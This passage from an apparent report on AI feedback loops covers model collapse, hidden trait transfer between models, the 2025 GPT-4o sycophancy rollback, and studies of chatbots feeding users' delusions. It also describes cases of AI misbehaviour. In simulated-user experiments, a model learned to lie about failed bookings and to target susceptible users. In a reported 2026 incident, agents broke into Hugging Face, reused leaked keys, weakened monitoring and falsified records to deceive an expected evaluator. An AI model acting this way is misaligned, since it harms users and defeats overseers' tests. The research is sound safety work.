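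The simplest example has one variable, such as height. Fit a normal distribution to $n$ samples, draw $n$ new samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and so on. The maximum-likelihood fit takes the variance to be the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because the sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, this estimate is on average too small by a factor of $1-1/n$. After $k$ rounds, the expected variance is

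$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=50$, each round removes 2% of the remaining variance, so after 50 rounds $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, is left. The standard deviation is then 60% of its original size. At the start, 1 person in 370 had a height at least three standard deviations from the average. After 50 rounds, heights that far from the average would occur less than once in a million. Larger samples slow the loss, and with $n=5{,}000$, 99% of the variance remains after 50 rounds.

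Correcting the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the expected variance constant but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This is because the errors multiply. If one round halves the variance and another raises it by half, the average change is zero, but after both rounds $0.5\times1.5=75\%$ of the original variance remains. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink.

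Rare words can vanish in a single round of training. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words, a random sample of 1,000 words misses it 37% of the time. A model that learns word frequencies only from a sample without the word will never produce it.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. The first model scored 34, and later generations trained without any original text scored 20 to 28 points higher. Performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data. The models generated text with a method that favours likely continuations,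 which may have sped up the loss of rare ones.

### What keeping the real data changes

In those experiments, each new dataset replaced all or most of the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding synthetic data to the original data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Prediction error rose when they replaced the data but not when they let it accumulate.

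They also proved a result for linear regression. If $L_1$ is the error of the first model, trained on real data, the error of the $n$th is

$$L_n^{\text{replace}}=n\,L_1\qquad\qquad L_n^{\text{accumulate}}=L_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le 1.64\,L_1$$

After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the original if each new batch of data replaces the old, and 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the $i$th batch is only $1/i$ of the data when it is added, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ of the original squared error. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference, because the error still grows without limit, though slowly, if each generation trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but written entirely by the previous model.

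Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites later work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a bounded error as avoiding collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. In the regression example, ten batches of real data would reduce the error to a tenth of $L_1$. The error with ten accumulated batches is about 15 times that, which is collapse by the second definition. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when accumulation avoids collapse in the first sense,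 it can produce a worse model than real data alone.

Current practice is closer to adding model output to existing data than to replacing that data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* describes models that train on a mixture of real data and output from several earlier generations, as machine-written text fills the web. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when all the data are synthetic, and reports that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. A developer that keeps its older human-written text is therefore unlikely to see total collapse. A gradual loss of rare material is more plausible, especially on subjects about which people write little new text.

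### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can also inherit a trait from data that show no sign of it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
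3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student, which is a copy of the same base model without the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names the same favourite animal as its teacher. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in models with public weights. They also found that misaligned teachers, whose training had made them behave harmfully, passed that behaviour on through the numbers, code and written reasoning they generated. In their tests, the transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

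The filter did not stop the transfer because there was nothing visible to remove. A teacher's bias can slightly change how often it picks each number, and a filter that checks sequences one at a time would miss this change because each sequence looks ordinary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) built artificial sequences by drawing each number at random, using the frequencies in a biased teacher's output. These sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another. In the second family, most of the signal probably lay in the order of the numbers or in how they related to the prompt.

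Cloud and colleagues' explanation for the role of the shared base model can be sketched in a line of algebra. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and the matrix $J$ describes how a change in weights affects the model's output on number tasks. The student's error in imitating the teacher is then about $J\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared error changes the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

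$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves them unchanged, even though the task has nothing to do with owls. This applies most directly to a teacher that acquired its trait through training, because instructing a teacher to love owls does not change its weights.

### How well the effect holds up

Nief and colleagues argued that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In their tests the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 12.9% without them.

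Feng and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up its teacher's preference without LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student named cats 3% of the time if all its weights were trained and 87% of the time with the smallest add-on. With 500,000 sequences, the effect was strong with both methods. Developers often use small add-ons and larger datasets to stop a model from learning quirks of its training examples, but here they strengthened the transfer.

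A shared base model helps a great deal, but it is not necessary either. Tang and colleagues trained many students and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every comparison student. With a shared base model, 97% of students did, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of training data, 19% did, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

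These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models tested, and none for a more complex bias, the opinion that AI is superior to humans. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) had more success with complex behaviour. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game it could not otherwise win. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

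In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers alone. When students learned from only the numbers, passing on the French habit took 50 times as much data, and the habit peaked at 17%. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a letter-counting skill did not transfer to a different base model. They do not claim to know how often this kind of transfer happens in commercial training.

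*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a safety problem. The researchers made teacher models misaligned by training them on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers then helped train student models on harmless prompts, while another model removed any misaligned answers from the teachers' text. The table gives the share of coherent but misaligned answers from students based on Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teachers.

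| How the student learned | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities for each next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The students in the second row never saw any of the teacher's text, so filtering it could not have protected them. In a separate test, removing misaligned answers from the students' own text did not lower the final rate either.

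Students that copied answers to the everyday prompts acquired only about two-thirds of the teachers' increase in misalignment. If every later generation passed on the same share, about 13% of the increase would remain after five generations. But a trait that also raises test scores, such as reward hacking, could persist because selection would favour it in each generation. None of these experiments followed a trait through five generations.

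### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers and learns from the scores. It typically writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. Training shifts the model toward answers like the first and away from those like the second. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. This saves the cost of human ratings, but when scoring, the model may miss the same mistakes it makes when writing.

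Suppose some answers contain an invented reference. The judge cannot tell that it is false, and scores these answers higher by $d$ because they look well supported. In an idealised version of preference training, the odds of such an answer after $k$ rounds are

$$\text{odds}_k=\text{odds}_0\,e^{kd/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. If 20% of answers contain an invented reference at the start and each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, the share reaches 65% after five rounds. The model's average score for itself rises throughout, so the training record shows steady improvement. If the judge scored both kinds of answer equally, $d$ would be zero and the share would stay at 20%. The blind spot therefore grows only when the mistake makes an answer look better.

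Training the judge on answers it chose can also cause the evaluator drift that Gong and colleagues describe. A second pass by the same model does not reliably fix this. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models often fail to correct an error even when shown where it is, and that flawed reflection can strengthen a false belief.

An outside check can reverse the trend. If a program looks up each reference and its results are used to halve the odds of an invented one in every round, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 0.75. After five rounds, the share of invented references is about 6%. Research on synthetic data supports the general idea. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites studies in which training on synthetic data worked better with outside verification, correctness labels or reliable human selection. It adds that these remedies assume the developer controls the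 loop, knows which model wrote the data, or has labels. A developer that collects unlabelled text from the web may have none of these.

A check also protects only the behaviour it tests. Absolute Zero's code checks, for example, did not preserve its refusals. Many automatic checks exist for mathematics and programming, but assessing honesty or caution in medical advice often requires human judgement.

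### Lost quality and lost safety

Gong and colleagues point out that model collapse does not necessarily violate a safety constraint. A collapsed model does no harm until someone relies on it, for example to recognise a rare disease. Developers can detect the problem by testing each generation on human-written text that was not in its training data, and then return to an older model and older data.

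A model may inherit an unsafe trait without any loss of quality. The student models in Dubiński and colleagues' study answered normally unless a prompt contained a female name, so a tester who never used one would have found nothing wrong. Testers have to look for the trait itself, in both the teacher and the student, and in situations that might trigger it.

This makes responsibility harder to assign when one company sells training data to another. The buyer cannot find a hidden trait by reading the data, and the seller may not know how the buyer will train on it. Feng and colleagues found that the same data can transfer a trait strongly under one training method and hardly at all under another. At a minimum, the seller could disclose which model wrote the data, so that the buyer could test that model or train a student built on a different base model.

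Gong and colleagues caution that similar failures in several later models do not prove that the models inherited them from an earlier one, since each may have learned the behaviour separately from a shared source. Showing that one model passed the behaviour to another requires records of where the training data came from and separate tests of each later model.

A misaligned model can be repaired if an aligned teacher model is available. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students on an aligned teacher's output, misalignment fell close to its original level, even though the training material was not specifically about safety. A company whose models help build their successors may find this harder, because the teacher may have inherited the same fault.

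## The 2025 GPT-4o update: users inside the training loop

Chatbot users can also pass a fault on to the next version, because companies train models on users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' reactions, which also led the company to release it.

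### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

The longer of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains its updates. The model writes replies to sample prompts, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the updated model behaves.

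The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

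Changing how much each reward signal counts can reverse the model's preference even if every rating stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The preference reverses once user feedback makes up more than a third of the total.

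Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

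The trial with users measured signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use. The update had been trained on the same kind of evidence, so a fault that made people like the model more would improve its results in both training and the trial. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they had no power to stop the release.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise, and some tried more dangerous requests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.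 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics look good. It was unusually frank about the update, but published no measurements of how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

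In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied models that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the data appear to confirm its original judgement.

A simpler case comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions, which gets them watched for longer. Suppose people would watch a certain video for 10 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds $k$ minutes. The outcome is then $10 + k$ times the prediction. Retraining sets the next prediction to the latest outcome:

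$$p_{t+1}=10+k\,p_t$$

If the first prediction is 10 minutes, the later ones are:

| Rounds of retraining | $k=0.5$ | $k=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 19.99 | 185.3 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 640.0 |

With $k=0.5$, each increase is half the previous one, and the prediction settles at $10/(1-0.5)=20$. With $k=1.1$, each increase is 10% larger than the last, so the prediction keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it, such as the length of the video. Perdomo and colleagues generalize this to models with many parameters, proving that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, but otherwise may never settle.

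At 20 minutes the model is exactly right, so a test of its accuracy would not show that half of the viewing comes from the platform's own promotion. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data it produces.

Another model may make people more predictable and therefore make smaller errors than the one retraining produces. Suppose an event has a probability of $0.7 + 0.25(p-0.5)$ when the model predicts $p$. Retraining settles at a prediction of 77%, which matches the true probability. If the model instead predicts 90%, the true probability is only 80%, but the average squared error is lower (0.170 compared with 0.179). The exaggerated prediction makes the event more certain, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A developer who searched directly for the lowest error would therefore choose a model that is less truthful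 and has more influence on people.

Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, which is the 10 minutes in the video example. He proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop the runaway growth. With $k=1.1$ and a penalty that halves every prediction, the prediction settles at 11.1 minutes. This is half the real viewing time, but if $k$ is the same for every video, the platform still ranks videos by their own appeal.

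If $k$ varies between videos, the ranking can be wrong even without a runaway. A video with a stable signal of 10 and $k=0.5$ settles at 20 minutes, while one with a stable signal of 8 and $k=0.7$ settles at 26.7 minutes. The less appealing video ranks higher because its viewers are easier to influence.

For a chatbot trained on ratings, the stable signal is how much an answer really helped, and $k$ is how far the chatbot changes what people approve of. The April update was a single update, and users' existing taste for agreement is enough to explain it, so it does not show that such a loop ran for many rounds. The theory describes what could happen if a company kept training its models on approval while those models changed users' standards.

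### Models that singled out susceptible users

The clearest experiments on this are from 2024 and use small models that are now far out of date. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned an error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

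The researchers then had most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from clues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

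Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In another attempt, a second model removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model began to talk users out of travelling instead.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of users who reward harmful advice, without anyone intending it. It does not measure how many real people would reward such advice, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each answer. Also in 2024, Pan and colleagues found harmful side effects when language models responded to feedback during use, with no retraining.

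### Sycophancy since the GPT-4o update

More recent studies include real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

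In an experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models. People who talked to it rated themselves 25% higher for being in the right than those who talked to the other version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions after a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether people later behaved differently. It does show why ratings are a poor guide here, since people gave higher ratings to the version that made them less willing to make amends.

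Human ratings do not always favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of human choices between chatbot answers, separating agreement with true claims from unjustified agreement. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the first dataset, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. For unsound moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in the second dataset, which records votes by users of a public website. It was −2.3 points in the third, whose designers recruited people across five countries to study differences in values. A company can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing whom it asks and what it asks them.

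The same study tested 14 models with messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of unjustified agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also responded to the April episode by offering more personalisation. Choosing a personality gives users more control, but a chatbot given more information about its user may also disagree less often. The messages were synthetic and another model graded the answers, although its grades matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

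### False beliefs that grow in conversation

Sycophancy can also create a loop within a conversation, without any change to the model's weights. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, the user becomes more confident, and the next message gives the chatbot more to agree with. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) call this bidirectional belief amplification. They simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, with copies of GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Since no people took part, this is evidence about how the model responds to paranoid messages, not human psychology.

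*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether careful reasoning protects a user from the loop. It uses a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs perfectly on the evidence but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, the user endorses one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current belief in it, and the chatbot reports one of two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim.

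Each fact changes the user's odds by a factor of $0.6/0.4=1.5$. Because $1.5^{12}$ is about 130, twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones would make the user 99% sure of the false claim. An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time, so the user rarely becomes that sure. A fully sycophantic chatbot invents facts to fit whatever the user says, and the user became 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds in half of the simulated conversations.

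Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helps but does not solve the problem. If the user states the false view, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot looks for a fact that supports it, and at least one of the two available facts does so $1-0.6^2=64\%$ of the time. The facts the user hears are all true, but more of them support the false claim than oppose it.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much. This user reached false conclusions far less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. A very sycophantic chatbot was easier to detect. A chatbot that selected which truths to tell was more likely to mislead these warned users than one that made things up, because the selection was harder to notice. The simulation does not predict how common such cases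 are, since real people differ from this ideal reasoner in many ways and most can consult other sources. But it does undermine the idea that only careless or irrational people are at risk.

Two studies of real conversations use records from the same small group. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They used a language model to label the messages, and found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots'. The sycophancy figure probably overstates harmful flattery, because it includes replies that merely summarise what the user said, as a good therapist might.

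Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of them. In about 10% it encouraged or assisted self-harm. Conversations tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or either side expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues found only a correlation, but a company that rewarded time spent on its product could reinforce these behaviours by accident.

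Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same people's records to estimate who influenced whom. Their statistical model uses earlier messages, with older ones counting less, to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. The model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it included only the user's influence on the chatbot. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or two, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

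The largest influence on the chatbot over time was its own earlier messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Part of the problem is that the chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has said, which a test of single replies would miss. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has said something harmful. Starting a new conversation would break this part of the loop, unless the chatbot's memory carried the delusion over.

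These results are inferred from timing, since an experiment that deliberately reinforced people's delusions would be unethical. An unmeasured factor, such as a developing illness, could have driven both sides of the conversation. About a third of the user messages labeled delusional were false positives when compared with human ratings. All 19 people had been harmed, so their records cannot be used to estimate how often this happens to other users or how often a chatbot talks someone out of a false belief.

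The name of the problem is disputed. A *folie à deux* is a delusion that one person passes to another, and *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The paper adds that the diagnosis is unknown in most reported cases. People have also built delusions around radio and television, but unlike either, chatbots reply, which makes it more plausible that they can strengthen a belief as well as supply its subject.

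### Did users agree to this?

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. On the company's community forum, one user in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked for a list of changes and a way to postpone or decline them. Another post there described the flattery as manipulation.

A person who clicks thumbs-up is judging one answer, but the click may also help change the answers that hundreds of millions of other people receive, which is a much larger thing to agree to. People who never rate anything also get the retrained model. Terms of service can give a company permission to use the ratings, but accepting them does not show that users understood the effects. The terms also do not cover people outside the conversation. In the experiment on personal conflicts, the person who might have received an apology had no say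 in how the chatbot behaved.

Asking every user to approve every update would be impractical, and old versions may have faults that a company needs to fix. But a company can announce changes in behaviour, test them on volunteers, and let people keep their ratings out of training. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to announce such changes and, in some cases, to test them on volunteers.

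The system may have changed what makes users happy, which weakens any argument a company may make that consent matters less if users are happy with the result. Judging an update only by users' approval afterwards resembles the reasoning of Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which replaces its goal with one that is easy to satisfy and then rates itself a complete success by the new goal. If flattery has taught people to expect praise, their preference for praise is weak evidence that the flattery was good for them.

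This argument can go too far. Teachers and friends also change what people value, and a student who learns to enjoy difficult music has not been manipulated. The tastes someone had before using a chatbot don't deserve special authority either. It matters more how the change happened and whether the person would still approve after learning this. A student can usually examine a teacher's reasons. The simulated customers who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that did not exist would have withdrawn their approval once they knew there was no booking.

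Some people knowingly approve of flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite a study in which one participant said that a chatbot was manipulating them, "just not in a bad way". The case for respecting that choice is good when someone wants encouragement with a hobby, weaker when the flattery affects other people, and weaker still when the flattery has damaged the person's ability to judge it.

### When feedback is a correction

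Users also helped to end the April episode by reacting to a fault that OpenAI's formal tests had missed. A company that ignored its users would probably make worse mistakes. Removing people from the loop would also leave all decisions about a chatbot's behaviour to its developer.

The complaints were more useful than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many users remembered how ChatGPT had behaved a week earlier, which gave them a standard of comparison outside the new model, and they could compare examples with one another in public. Their complaints also reached people who could withdraw the update, whereas the ratings had gone into a reward signal that made agreeable answers more likely. The complaints therefore came close to external correction as defined earlier.

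Ratings can serve the same purpose when users can check the answer themselves. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code finds out whether it works, however confident the explanation sounded. In Hardt's terms, the programmer's rating contains a strong stable signal. A rating of advice about a quarrel contains much less of that signal, because the user often has only their own side of the story and the chatbot's opinion of it. Paid evaluators' ratings have a similar weakness if the evaluators can see only what the system shows them.

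The timing of feedback also matters. A user may give a false booking confirmation a thumbs-up straight away, but would not do so after arriving at the airport. OpenAI said after the episode that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help in cases like this. It would not help where the user's own judgement changes over time and the mistake stays hidden. Someone who has spent three months developing a delusion with a chatbot may be more satisfied than at the start, and training on that satisfaction would reward the model for the harm. The correction then has to come from someone whose judgement the conversation has not shaped, such as a relative, a doctor or an independent tester.

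## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents: agents that reasoned about their evaluators

Even an independent test is a weaker check if the system can work out how it is scored and acts on that knowledge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test scored them. The agents left notes, tools and passwords for one another, so one agent's output became another's input, though they did not retrain themselves. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour.

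### From a shared notice board to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and use weaknesses in software. Each task requires an agent to retrieve a secret text, called a flag, by using one particular weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had also switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability.

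According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The note was in a shared service that existed only for installing software. Other agents found such notes and replied, and by late May they were also using the service to reach the internet. Their activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.

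A day later, an agent with an impossible task asked for help in the rebuilt service, and its request started a new message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to study what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found working passwords on the public internet on 10 July, got into the company's servers the next day, and lost access on 13 July.

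About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, among other things.

The agents then returned to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI also reported that five agents used other agents' work that day to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. A second board had appeared after the first was wiped, and stopping one group of agents did not remove what it had left for later agents.

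### Hiding a cheat from a check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks. But some of them had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent found the flag in the intended way. The agents spent days trying to deceive the evaluator they expected to run this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the deception had no effect on their scores.

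iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues corrected this explanation, concluding that most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer. They had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives are hard to separate because a record of another agent's attempt may reveal both a solution and how it was graded.

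Ordinary reward hacking raises the score, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its log markers. The agents in July already had the answer but kept working, because they expected an evaluator to ask how they had got it. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record showed that it had seen a flag too early, and they warned newcomers not to look. They also developed ways to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. At least 96 of about 1,300 records (7%) contained steps falsified this way, though all the cases the researchers found were small trials.

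A good score is weaker evidence when the evaluator is part of what the agent reasons about. Suppose a share $p$ of a developer's candidate models are unsafe, that safe ones always pass a safety test, and that an unsafe one passes with probability $m$. The share of unsafe models among those that pass is

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)}$$

If 10% of models are unsafe and the test misses one in ten of those, $m=0.1$ and only 1.1% of the models that pass are unsafe. If 80% of the unsafe models recognise the test and behave well during it, and the test still misses one in ten of the rest, then $m=0.8+0.2\times0.1=0.82$. In that case, 8.4% of the models that pass are unsafe, only slightly below the original 10%. A second test of the same kind would reduce the figure from 1.1% to 0.1% in the first case. In the second case, if the same models recognise the test again, the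 figure would only fall from 8.4% to 8.2%.

### How often models recognise a test

One of the two main ways researchers have measured evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both people and models did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

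The other method is to count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of conversations in an automated safety test, according to its system card, Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's test results. This method misses cases where the model recognizes the possibility but doesn't mention it.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often included references to being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

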